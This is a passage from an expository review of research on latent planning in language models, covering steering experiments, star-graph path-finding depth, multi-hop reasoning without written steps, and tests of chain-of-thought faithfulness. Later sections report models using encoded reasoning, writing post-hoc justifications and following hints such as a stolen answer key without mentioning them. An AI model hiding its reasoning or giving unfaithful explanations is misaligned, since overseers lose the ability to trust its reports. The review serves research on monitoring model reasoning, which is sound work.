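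As in the rhyme experiments, they added the vector at a single position near the end of the question, and the last word was usually the most effective position. In every model, steering from a noun like "elephant" towards one like "whale" reduced the use of "an" and increased the use of "a", and steering in the opposite direction did the reverse. Steering changed the noun itself less reliably. On questions that strongly suggested one noun, steering produced the other noun much less often than questions that suggested that other noun did. It worked better on neutral questions.

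Maar and colleagues take the change of article as evidence of backward planning, but the steering vector may encode the article as well as the noun. Every pair combines a noun that takes "an" with one that takes "a", so the average difference between their questions includes anything the model has already represented about the article. The researchers also counted articles and nouns separately, so an answer could add to the total for "a" without containing "whale". A useful control would be to steer between two nouns that both take "an", such as "elephant" and "owl", which should change the noun but not the article.

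They did control for order of influence in a smaller experiment with verbs. Gemma3 27B answered questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" after the opening "Now there". For this question, steering towards 1 made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. To check whether steering had changed only the verb, which had then changed the number, the researchers removed the steering and added "is" to the prompt. The model never wrote "1", so the steering must have influenced the number in some other way.

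That result depends heavily on one question. Across the ten test questions whose answer was 3, steering produced "is" only 9.4% of the time on average. If the question about keys was one of them, it accounts for nearly the whole average. Steering from 1 to 3 instead changed the verb in 53% of cases but never changed the number, as one would expect if the vector influenced the verb without a plan for the number.

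### Criteria for planning in any text

Articles and verbs are convenient for studying planning because a researcher knows in advance which word depends on which. Nainani and colleagues tried to detect plans in text where nobody has identified these dependencies. They used features from sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and set two formal criteria for a planning feature.

The first is future-token encoding. Let $W_l[f]$ be the direction that feature $f$ adds to the activations at layer $l$, and let $U$ be the matrix that converts activations into token scores. The feature encodes a future token $y_m$ if that token is among the $K$ tokens the direction promotes most:

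$$y_m \in \mathrm{TopK}\left(U\,W_l[f]\right)$$

The other criterion, precursor influence, is causal. The researchers subtract a multiple of the direction from the activations $x$ at one position $t$ and let the model write on from there:

$$x_{l,t} \leftarrow x_{l,t}-\alpha W_l[f], \qquad \alpha>0$$

For some $\alpha$, this must remove $y_m$ and change both the next token and a token leading up to $y_m$. A feature that encodes $y_m$ but affects the text only immediately before that token counts as improvisation.

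Their semi-automated pipeline applies these definitions in five steps:

1. Find the smallest set of features that can recover at least 60% of the model's prediction for the next token when all others are set to zero.
2. Keep the features that promote a token the model writes later, and group those that promote the same token at the same layer and position. A group has about 50 members on average.
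3. Subtract each group as a whole at several strengths, and keep those that meet the causal criterion without reducing the output to nonsense.
4. Work backwards through the text to find the earliest position where subtracting the features still removes the later token.
5. Test the remaining features just before the later token, and label them improvisation if they affect it only there.

### Planning and improvisation in code

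Nainani and colleagues ran the pipeline on short Python exercises from the Mostly Basic Programming Problems collection. They used the first 60 that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B solved. The pipeline gave 24 of them a clear label, planning for 13 and improvisation for 11. The model could also switch between the two within a single exercise. The table shows three of the planning cases.

| Exercise | Next token | Planned token | Original code | Code after subtraction |
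|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort pairs by their second value | `,` | `1` | `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])` | `sorted(marks)` |
| Find the *n*th tetrahedral number | `(` | `2` | `(n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6` | `tetrahedral_number(n-1) + 1` |
| Form the largest number from a list of digits | `digits` | `sort` | `digits.sort()` | `max_num = 0` |

Python counts from zero, so `x[1]` in the sorting exercise refers to the second value in each pair. Nainani and colleagues argue that the model writes the comma because it plans to write that "1" eight tokens later. When they subtracted the features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the code no longer passed its tests.

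The causal criterion can't quite establish this. Once the model has closed the bracket, it has no place to write the "1", so the "1" disappears because the next token changed. A feature that only helped to predict the comma, and happened to promote "1" as well, would also meet the criterion. The researchers could check by subtracting the features and then supplying the original comma, much as Maar and colleagues supplied "is". If the model then no longer wrote "1", the features must do more than predict the comma.

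In the tetrahedral case, the pipeline traces the plan for "2" back to a feature at the word "find", in the instruction "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". The words "tetrahedral number" come after "find", and a transformer can't use later tokens, so the feature can't represent a plan for this formula. There may be a plan at a later position, but this feature meets the criteria without being one. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that some features meet both criteria even though most of the tokens they promote are unrelated to the task.

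They also ran the pipeline on the carrot couplet from the Claude experiment. Gemma-2-2B completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No features met both criteria at any point in the line, and the features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last word. The researchers conclude that the model improvised. However, they also found features for sounds such as "et", and their method, which looks for features that promote a particular future word, could miss a plan for a rhyme sound alone. Their conclusion therefore doesn't contradict the rhyme steering results of Maar and colleagues, which concern sounds more than words.

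### Base and instruction-tuned models

Nainani and colleagues then gave the 24 labelled exercises to the base version of Gemma-2-2B. It solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. If its six failures were randomly distributed among the 24 exercises, the chance that all six would be planning exercises is about 1%. But the planning exercises may simply be harder. The instruction-tuned model's perfect score isn't informative, because the researchers chose exercises it could solve.

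The failures suggest that the base model plans, but less well. On the tetrahedral exercise, it had features for "2" and for a minus sign, and the minus sign led it to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign features, it wrote the correct one. In the digits exercise, its features pointed to "max" rather than "sort", and it never sorted the digits. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans but doesn't create the ability to plan.

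Instruction tuning didn't consistently help on the agreement tasks. Hanna and Ameisen found that base Qwen-3 models with at least 1.7 billion parameters wrote "an" more reliably than the tuned versions, but only tuned models reached high recall of "is" in the subtraction problems. They attribute this difference to the training data, because the sentences with articles resemble ordinary text and the subtraction problems resemble the mathematics that instruction tuning emphasises.

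### From one word ahead to a whole line

The article test is good evidence that a language model can use a word it hasn't written yet to choose the word before it. It doesn't show that the model can keep a goal active while it writes. The noun only has to influence the next token, so a single forward pass at "is" is enough. Once "an" is in the text, the model can work out "accountant" again from the description. In a couplet, by contrast, the model has to carry the goal across many tokens or recover it in time, and it has far more than two ways to continue at each step.

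Success with articles also does not seem to lead to longer planning by itself. Qwen-3 14B writes "an" reliably but shows no strong backward planning in couplets. The mechanisms differ too. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry the rhyme in Gemma2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions. Hanna and Ameisen think models learn to plan bit by bit, starting with common patterns where planning reduces their training error most.

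Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why pretraining may not encourage planning much. During pretraining, a model predicts each token of an existing text and then receives the correct token, whatever it predicted. A model that fails to predict "an" is still given "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so its mistake doesn't make the noun harder to predict. When a model learns from its own text, as in reinforcement learning, a badly chosen word can spoil what follows. They expect this to create more pressure to plan, but they didn't test it.

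They did test plans of intermediate length. They took features that had promoted a particular rhyme word in the couplets before the model wrote it, then strengthened them while the model continued simple children's stories. Sometimes the model led up to the word with a whole phrase, such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream". Larger models did this more often, but even with the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding words to fit it.

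## Finding a path with no written steps

Researchers can also test for hidden planning without examining activations. They give a model a task that requires looking several steps ahead, don't let it write any of the steps, and check its answers. If the model is right more often than it would be by guessing, and the task has no shortcut that gives the answer without those steps, then the model must have worked them out internally.

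In *The Depth Ceiling* (April 2026), Xu, Jettkant and Ruis had models look for a path through a graph, a puzzle designed to rule out shortcuts. They reported that models trained only on correct answers learned to look at most five steps ahead, and they treat this as a limit on what models can discover by themselves. In later experiments, models trained differently have looked much further ahead on the same puzzle.

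### A graph with three branches

A star graph has a central node, the source, and several branches of equal length. This one has three branches of three nodes each, with invented labels:

```
      14 --- 3 ---- 27
     /
    8 ---- 5 ---- 31 --- 12
     \
      22 --- 9 ---- 40
```

The model receives only a shuffled list of the drawing's connections, such as "31 12, 8 22, 3 27, 8 5, 9 40, 14 3, 5 31, 22 9, 8 14", along with the source (8) and a target at the end of one branch (12). It has to name the first node after the source on the path to the target, which is 5.

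Xu and colleagues ask only for this node because the rest of the path is trivial. Node 5 leads only to 31, and 31 only to 12, so a model could copy those steps from the list one at a time. Only the choice at the source requires looking ahead. The easiest way to make that choice is to work backwards through the list, which pairs 12 with 31, 31 with 5, and 5 with the source.

The part of the graph near the source contains no clue to the answer. Nodes 14, 5 and 22 each begin a branch of the same length and have the same number of connections. The labels are random, the order of the list carries no information, and no test graph appears in the training data. A model that doesn't trace the path can only guess among the three neighbours and will be right a third of the time.

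Xu and colleagues define the planning depth, *m*, as the number of nodes on a branch, so this graph has depth three. They leave out depth two, where the answer is simply the node paired with the target.

### When a score counts as planning

Guessing succeeds half the time with two branches but only a tenth of the time with ten. To make the results comparable, Xu and colleagues convert accuracy into a skill score, where *k* is the number of branches:

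$$\text{Skill}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\frac{1}{k}}{1-\frac{1}{k}}$$

A skill of 1 means that every answer is right, and 0 means that the model does no better than guessing. A model counts as having latent planning capacity at a given depth if, for at least one of five numbers of branches (2, 3, 4, 5 or 10), guessing would produce a skill as high as the model's less than once in 100,000 tries.

Suppose a model is tested on 100 graphs with ten branches each. Guessing would get about 10 right. The threshold is 26, which gives a skill of (0.26 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 0.178. A model with 26 correct answers counts as having latent planning capacity at that depth, although it is wrong about 74% of the time. With 2,048 test graphs, the number used for the open models, about 13% accuracy would be enough.

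This is a reasonable way to detect a weak ability, but a ceiling measured this way is the greatest depth at which a model shows any sign of planning. Its answers may be reliable only at shallower depths.

### Training on one depth at a time

Xu and colleagues trained a small transformer with 8 layers and 1.6 million parameters from scratch, and fine-tuned five existing language models. In each training run, all the graphs had the same depth and number of branches, and the only feedback was the correct first node. They started at depth three and increased the depth by one each time, until the model failed with every number of branches.

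| Model | Training graphs per run | Greatest depth learned | Numbers of branches solved at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | all five |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | all five |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 2, 3, 5, 10 |

The fine-tuned models nearly always either solved a type of graph almost perfectly or did no better than guessing, so the low threshold for success makes little difference here. Larger models could plan surprisingly little deeper than small ones. GPT-4o, a large commercial model from 2024, learned to plan only two steps deeper than a small transformer that can be trained on one graphics processor. Larger models did cope better with many branches. All the fine-tuned models succeeded with ten branches at depth three, where the small transformer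 failed.

Models learned in two stages. A model first learned to name some neighbour of the source, which raised its accuracy to the level of guessing. Its accuracy then either jumped to near-perfect or stayed where it was. When the small transformer failed to make that jump, it went on to memorise its training graphs. It didn't get past depth three even with up to 32 layers, 8 attention heads or a vector four times as wide.

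The last column of the table suggests that luck also plays a part. Qwen3-32B learned depth five with four and five branches but failed with two and three, which make smaller graphs. GPT-4o failed at depth five only with four branches. These gaps would be expected if training finds the strategy only some of the time, whereas a fixed limit on depth would not produce them. If so, repeated training runs from different starting points might occasionally succeed at depth six. The amount of training data also differed a lot between models, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might increase the depth models can reach, though they doubt that data alone would.

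### Going deeper than the training

The fine-tuned models could apply their strategy at greater depths than those at which they could learn it. After Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o had learned depth five, Xu and colleagues tested them on deeper graphs without further training. They report eight as the greatest depth at which these models beat guessing, although one passage in the paper implies nine for GPT-4o. Models trained directly on depths six, seven or eight never beat guessing.

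A model trained only on graphs of depth five could sometimes solve a graph of depth eight, while a model trained on graphs of depth eight could not. The network can evidently do the computation at least some of the time, but it fails to learn it from deep graphs alone.

On graphs deeper than those in their training, models often wrongly named a node that was on the correct branch but too far from the source, such as 31 instead of 5 in the graph above. For Qwen2.5-7B, 95% of the errors were of this kind. A model that traces the path back from the target and stops too early would make this mistake, whereas a model that guesses would name one of the source's neighbours. The share was smaller for more capable models, perhaps because they learn several strategies at once, as Xu and colleagues suggest.

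### GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off

Outside researchers couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues could only prompt a March 2026 version. It passed their test up to depth five without examples. It reached depth seven but failed at eight when the prompt included three solved examples with the same depth and number of branches as the problem being tested.

The figure of five probably understates what GPT-5.4 could do without examples. At depth six, its skill was between 0.10 and 0.23 for every number of branches, just short of the threshold in some cases. That corresponds to about 207 correct answers out of 500, compared with about 138 from guessing. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so GPT-5.4 would have passed at depth six if the test had combined the five sets of graphs.

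GPT-5.4's figure of seven is also hard to compare with GPT-4o's five, because Xu and colleagues knew exactly which graphs GPT-4o was fine-tuned on. GPT-5.4's original training may have included path-finding problems of many depths, and OpenAI hasn't published enough about it for outsiders to check. Xu and colleagues treat seven as a lower bound on what the model could discover with fine-tuning, because fine-tuning did at least as well as examples in the prompt for every other model they compared. Their inference seems likely to be right, but it extrapolates from weaker models.

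GPT-5.4 normally reasons in text that users can't see. The researchers turned this off by setting its reasoning effort to "none", but they had to trust that the setting worked. If the model still wrote even a few hidden tokens, its score would no longer measure planning within a forward pass. With an open model, researchers run the network themselves and can see every token.

Token counts can partly check whether a model has stopped writing out its reasoning. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) compared models with reasoning on and off, and kept only the 77 pairs in which reasoning was verifiably off when it was meant to be. The typical model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on, so a model that kept reasoning at length would be easy to spot. A few extra tokens would be harder to notice, but they could still help the model, because each node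 it writes down in a star graph saves it a step.

### Signs of backtracking

The errors suggest that models work back from the target, and Xu and colleagues looked for the same strategy in the small transformer's attention patterns. They measured the backtracking ratio, which is the share of the last token's attention to the list of connections that falls on the correct branch. If the model spreads its attention evenly over *k* branches, the ratio is 1/*k*, or 0.25 with four branches.

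At depth four, where the model failed, the ratios for 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches were 0.49, 0.34, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10, almost exactly the 1/*k* expected if attention were spread evenly over *k* branches. At depth three, where it succeeded with up to five branches, the ratio was well above 1/*k* for three or more branches. In the attention maps for four and five branches, the last token attends to the target in the lower layers and to connections closer and closer to the source in higher layers.

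With two branches, the ratio stayed near one half even though the model succeeded. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model follows one branch outward and, if that branch doesn't lead to the target, picks the other by elimination. This explanation is plausible, but it means we can't use the ratio to distinguish success from failure when there are two branches.

Attention patterns show where information could have come from, but not whether the model used it. Xu and colleagues did not report intervening on these patterns, for example by blocking attention to the connection between 5 and 31 in the layer where it seems to matter and checking whether the answer changed. The attention evidence also comes only from the small transformer, so the case for backtracking in the large models rests on the errors those models make.

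### Twenty steps in writing

As a control, Xu and colleagues trained models to write the steps down, working back from the target. For the graph above, the output would be "12 31 5", with the answer last. Each number the model writes becomes part of its input, so finding the next number takes only one more lookup.

With this training, the open language models solved graphs of depth 20 almost perfectly after about 20 updates. The small transformer also improved but still failed on some graphs with many branches. The deep graphs are therefore not hard in themselves, since a model learns the task almost immediately when it has seen the steps written out and can write each step.

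The control lets the models write the intermediate steps, but it also shows them those steps during training. To separate these effects, Xu and colleagues started training with written steps and removed them one at a time until the model had to answer immediately. The small transformer then solved graphs with two branches up to depth six without writing anything, twice the depth it had reached when trained on answers alone. It still failed at depth four with three or more branches. Being shown the steps therefore helps even when the model can't write them later, though a network this small has other limits.

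### Discovering a strategy and executing it

Earlier studies of path-finding seemed to contradict each other. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) introduced the star-graph task and found that models failed it completely. But in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to search many steps ahead with near-perfect accuracy. Xu and colleagues reconcile these results by distinguishing discovering a strategy in training from executing it afterwards.

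Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models to write the whole path from source to target. Because training always shows the model the correct tokens so far, it can find 31 after "8 5" by looking for the pair that starts with 5, without knowing where the path is going. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The model quickly learns to predict every node but the first this way, and training on those nodes then doesn't teach it to look ahead.

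They confirmed that the models had learned the cheat by giving them a randomly chosen neighbour of the source as the first node. The models nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the target, but they guessed when they had to choose the first node themselves.

That leaves the first node as the only source of feedback about planning, and Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that it is too little to learn from. If finding the node takes *l* steps and the model could learn any of *C* operations at each step, there are $C^l$ possible combinations, and only one gives the right answer. With ten operations, that is 1,000 combinations for three steps and a million for six. A model that has learned five of the six steps correctly scores no better than one that has learned none, so nothing guides it towards the full solution. The argument relies on simplifying assumptions about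 how networks learn, but it fits the abrupt failures that Xu and colleagues later observed.

Part of the contradiction disappears when path length is measured the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan count the source in a path's length, so their paths of length five have depth four in Xu and colleagues' terms. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) gives a graph with two such paths as an example of how small a graph the original models failed on. Xu and colleagues' small transformer also fails at depth four and succeeds only at depth three.

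The Clever Hans cheat does not fully explain why models fail to find the path. Xu and colleagues train their models only on the first node, so the models have no earlier part of the path to copy from, yet they still fail starting at depths of four to six. This training removes the cheat but still gives the models no feedback about intermediate steps.

Saparov and colleagues also asked the model only for the next node, but they mixed graphs of different depths in training. A model can learn to look two steps ahead on the easy graphs, then extend the same method to three, four and more. Their six-layer transformer learned to search up to 20 steps ahead. When they limited the training graphs to 12 steps, it could also search 13 and 14 steps ahead, but no further.

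The researchers used activation patching and related interventions to work out how the network found the path. For every node, the network stores a set of other nodes that can be reached from it, and each layer merges these sets, rather than tracing one path at a time. In principle, each layer can double the number of steps covered, from one to two, then four, then eight, which is how six layers could cover 20 steps. The method identified this algorithm in most of the trained model's test cases but not in an untrained network.

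The two studies differ in other ways besides mixed depths. Saparov and colleagues used 883 million training examples, while Xu and colleagues used 100,000 for their small transformer. Saparov and colleagues' network could also attend to later tokens, which ordinary language models can't do. The mixed-depth explanation is convincing, but a cleaner test would train Xu and colleagues' transformer on graphs of depths three to eight together and change nothing else.

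Even with mixed depths, Saparov and colleagues found that fewer training runs succeeded as the graphs grew larger, and that larger models did no better. They conclude that scaling alone is unlikely to make standard training produce reliable search.

### Other ways of training

If discovery is what limits the models, changing the training should raise that limit with little change to the network. Several studies have found this. Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the correct path from the models during training, so they had to predict all its nodes from the graph alone. The models then succeeded on some of the easier graphs, and they learned the nodes near the target first, as expected if they were working backwards. On most graphs, however, this training was too hard for them to learn anything.

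*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that models trained to predict several tokens at once solve a star graph with two paths of five nodes, where ordinary training fails. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), models that also learn to predict their own next hidden state solve almost every graph tested, including one with seven branches of six nodes each. These models still learned from whole paths, so their results show the effect of a different objective but cannot be compared directly with training on the first node alone.

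The largest increase came in November 2026, with *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) used the graphs of Xu and colleagues to compare training on the answer alone with training that also supervised the intermediate steps. They count the steps back from the target to the answer, which is one fewer than the number of nodes on a branch. No model wrote any steps before answering under either kind of training. In Xu and colleagues' terms, training on the answer alone took Qwen3-1.7B to depth three and Qwen3-4B to depth four, about as deep as before. With the extra supervision, they reached depths of 19 and 16, and the longest runs on graphs with three branches reached 32.

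The limit of five that Xu and colleagues found in April therefore applies to learning from final answers alone, and doesn't show how far a standard transformer can search in one forward pass. They suggest that a model that can't plan deeply in its activations has to write its reasoning down, where others can read it. That may hold for models that never get feedback on hidden steps, but Ashuach and colleagues show that anyone who can fine-tune a model could deliberately remove the limit.

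*Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a theoretical paper from September, calls a task serial if its steps can't be run in parallel. It argues that on the most serial tasks, a model that answers in one pass does no better than guessing, however it was trained. Star graphs are easier, because a network can merge sets of nodes to cover many steps in a few layers. A network with a fixed number of layers must still fail at some graph depth, but that depth can be far beyond five.

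### Facts in place of graphs

Star graphs are artificial, but researchers have run similar tests with real-world facts. These tests use multi-hop questions, in which each step depends on the answer to the one before. One example asks for the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. The model has to recall that Pushkin died at 37, that Nebraska was the 37th state, and that Nebraska's flower is the goldenrod. If it has to answer immediately, without writing any steps, it can hold the age and the state only in its activations.

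Memorised associations are a bigger problem here than in star graphs. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided them by fine-tuning models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models couldn't combine two invented facts without writing the step in between, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. That success is good evidence of hidden reasoning, because no training text could have contained the combined answer.

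Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested newer models on questions about real facts, including the one about Pushkin. He chose questions for which guessing a common answer would rarely work. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 reached 31% and 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 60% and 34%. On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro include a boost from adding a string of irrelevant numbers after each question.

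The Gemini result depends even more than the GPT-5.4 result on trusting that the model did not reason without showing it, because Google offers no way to turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's answer for it and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. He notes a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the service reporting it, which would make the scores too high. The unusual format could also have made them too low.

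Recalling the facts is part of the difficulty. When Greenblatt supplied lookup tables for each step and repeated the problem and the tables in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 answered all the two- and three-step questions correctly and over 75% of the four-step ones. That version resembles a star graph, where everything the model needs is in the prompt. The number of steps a model can take without writing them down therefore depends on what each step involves, so a limit measured on one task can't be assumed to hold for another.

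When a model fails without written reasoning, the lack of written steps isn't always the cause. Dai and Fan asked models to count identical items in a list, and found that turning reasoning on didn't change the typical model's limit. On a task that involved tracking moving objects, reasoning raised the limit severalfold. They explain that a note helps only if the model can tie it to a place in the text, which is difficult when all the items look the same. To show that a model fails because it lacks written steps, researchers have to let it write them and see it succeed, as Xu and colleagues did at depth 20.

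### A search within one forward pass

Xu and colleagues call the ability they measure latent planning, but it differs from the planning in the couplet experiments. A model writing a couplet chooses the goal itself, has to keep or recover it over several words, and eventually writes it. In a star graph, the prompt gives the goal, the model writes only the first step towards it, and the computation ends with that token, so the model never has to hold on to a goal while it writes something else. The goal does influence that step, which is the part of planning that was hard to show in open models' rhymes.

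Searching deeply and keeping a plan active for a long time are therefore separate abilities. A model could find a seven-node path in one forward pass and still improvise every line of a poem, while another could keep a rhyme word active for a whole line but fail to find a path in a graph of depth four.

A modified star graph task could test whether a model can find the first node of the path early and hold it while writing something else. The model would read the graph, write a sentence on another subject, and then name the node. Researchers would block its attention to the list of connections as soon as it began the sentence. If it answered correctly, it must have found the node before the sentence and carried it through in its activations.

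## Testing whether a written plan is the one followed

The star-graph experiments test what a model can plan in its activations by stopping it from writing. When a model does write a plan before it answers, it may not follow that plan. It may already have an answer and write steps to fit it, or the plan may be one of several influences on the answer. Researchers need causal evidence to tell whether the model followed the plan, as they do for an internal plan, but they can get it by editing words instead of activations.

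### Four edits to a written plan

Suppose a user wants to serve a roast at seven and says that it needs two hours in the oven and 20 minutes to rest. The user asks when to start cooking, and the model writes a short plan: "Dinner is at seven. The roast has to rest for 20 minutes, so it comes out at 6:40. It needs two hours in the oven, so it goes in at 4:40." Then it answers "4:40". (The example is invented.)

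If researchers delete the plan and the model still answers 4:40, it didn't need the plan to reach that answer. It may still have used the plan when it had one, just as a person who can do a sum in their head may read the result off a page instead. If the answer changes, the plan made a difference, but perhaps not because of its content. Extra tokens let the model do more computation, and a prompt that forbids reasoning may change the answer just because it is unfamiliar.

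The researchers can also cut the plan short, keeping only "Dinner is at seven", and ask for the answer. If the model still outputs 4:40, it may have had the answer before it wrote anything, or it may have finished the sum in its activations after the text stopped, and this test can't distinguish the two. If the model gets the time right only when the text includes the sentence about 6:40, that sentence contributes to the answer.

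The most informative edit introduces an error. The researchers change 6:40 to 6:10, delete everything after it, and let the model continue. They have to delete the rest because the last sentence contains "4:40", which the model could copy. If the model now answers 4:10, it used the new time, since general disruption would be unlikely to produce exactly that answer. If it still answers 4:40, it either didn't use the written plan or corrected the error, and the continuation may show which.

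Finally, the researchers can reword the plan, for example as "We eat at seven, and the meat comes out at 6:40 to rest." If the answer stays the same, the exact wording probably wasn't carrying hidden information, though a model that ignores the plan would also give the same answer. If the answer changes, the original wording may have carried hidden information, or the paraphrase may have lost a detail.

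### How much the answer depends on the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran tests like these on an assistant model with 175 billion parameters in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They call reasoning faithful if it accurately represents the process that led to the answer. The model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, the researchers sampled 100 chains of thought, which averaged four sentences.

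In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the people own at least four. Lanham and colleagues then changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning and let it continue. It arrived at 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. They describe this as picking the closest option, although 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%. The edit still changed the model's answer from correct to incorrect, so the answer depended on the written reasoning.

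The table shows results for five of the eight sets. The researchers measured sensitivity by plotting how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the original reasoning came before the cut or the mistake, then taking the area above the curve. This area is zero if the answer never changes.

| Question set | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Sensitivity to cutting | Sensitivity to mistakes |
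|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the algebra problems, the chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60% of the time. On the easy science questions, it changed fewer than 10% of answers, and the model was right 96% of the time with or without it. The logic and text-completion results show that a model can depend on reasoning that doesn't help it. Written reasoning raised accuracy on logic by only one percentage point and lowered it on text completion by almost five, but the answers still changed when the researchers edited the text.

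The mistake test is noisy. The researchers estimate that at least 80% of the inserted mistakes were plausible, so some edits may have given the model no reason to change its answer. But the model also wrote a new continuation after each mistake, which can change the answer by chance.

Rewording the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, which is evidence that the phrasing doesn't carry hidden information. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answer more often for a model with 13 billion parameters than for the one with 175 billion, presumably because the larger model could answer more of the questions without writing anything.

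The format of a model's written reasoning also affects how much its answer depends on that reasoning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports that errors in the reasoning changed the answer much more often when the model had split the question into subquestions than when it had written an ordinary chain of thought.

### Metrics for three ways reasoning can mislead

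More recently, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turned such edits into three scores that need only the model's own probabilities. Let $p$ be the probability of the model's answer after its original chain of thought, and $p'$ the probability of the same answer when the model writes no reasoning. Then

$$\text{Necessity}=\frac{\log p-\log p'}{-(\log p+\log p')}$$

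A score near 0 means the answer is about as likely without the reasoning, and a score near 1 means the answer is far less likely without it. Substantivity uses the same formula, but $p'$ is the probability after the researchers replace the reasoning with equally long text about an unrelated task. Paraphrasability compares the original reasoning with a reworded version and reverses the sign, so it is negative if rewording makes the answer less likely.

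The formula can exaggerate small differences when the model is nearly certain. Necessity is 0.83 if deleting the reasoning lowers the answer's probability from 99% to 90%, but only 0.69 if it lowers the probability from 60% to 6%, even though the reasoning mattered more in the second case. A high score doesn't mean that the model would usually fail without its written reasoning.

To check the scores on models with known faults, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on three kinds of puzzle, with 5,000 examples of each. The table describes the training and the scores they expected.

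| Reasoning | Training examples | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Question, worked solution, answer | positive | near 0 | positive |
| Post-hoc | As above, but the question includes the answer | near 0 | unpredictable | unpredictable |
| Encoded | A codebook replaces numbers and key terms in the solution | positive | negative | positive |
| Internalised | Reasoning about a different puzzle, then the right answer | positive | near 0 | near 0 |

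As training progressed, the score meant to detect each fault fell, as expected: necessity in the post-hoc model, paraphrasability in the encoded one and substantivity in the internalised one. These signals varied by puzzle, and the one for encoded reasoning sometimes faded later in training.

The post-hoc model is an easy case, though, because the prompt that tells it not to reason also gives it the correct answer to copy. Its low necessity score confirms that the measure falls when the written reasoning isn't needed. A model that works out an answer by itself and then writes a justification might be harder to detect, because no one knows when it reached the answer. Liu and colleagues also warn that deleting or replacing the reasoning takes some models further from their training than others, which could make the reasoning look more necessary than it is.

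### Hints that models follow but don't mention

Researchers can also edit the question instead of the reasoning. They ask it once as it stands and once with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they biased models, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or by arranging the answers in the worked examples in a pattern. The models' answers followed these cues, but their explanations didn't mention them.

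In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the method to models trained to reason at length. By Young's account, they added six types of hint to exam questions and found that, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so the omissions weren't due to brevity.

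Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models, 498 questions and his own versions of the six hints:

- a Stanford professor believes the answer is the target
- the model chose the target in an earlier conversation
- the target always appears as option A
- a tag in the question gives the target as the answer key
- the automatic grader expects the target
- someone has obtained the target by breaking into the answer database

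Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates exclude the option-A hint because it adds no text. Models disclosed the hint 79.4% of the time when it was a stolen answer, 53.9% when it was a professor's opinion, and only 35.5% when it was their own supposed earlier choice. The number of parameters a model uses for each token was a weak predictor of its disclosure rate.

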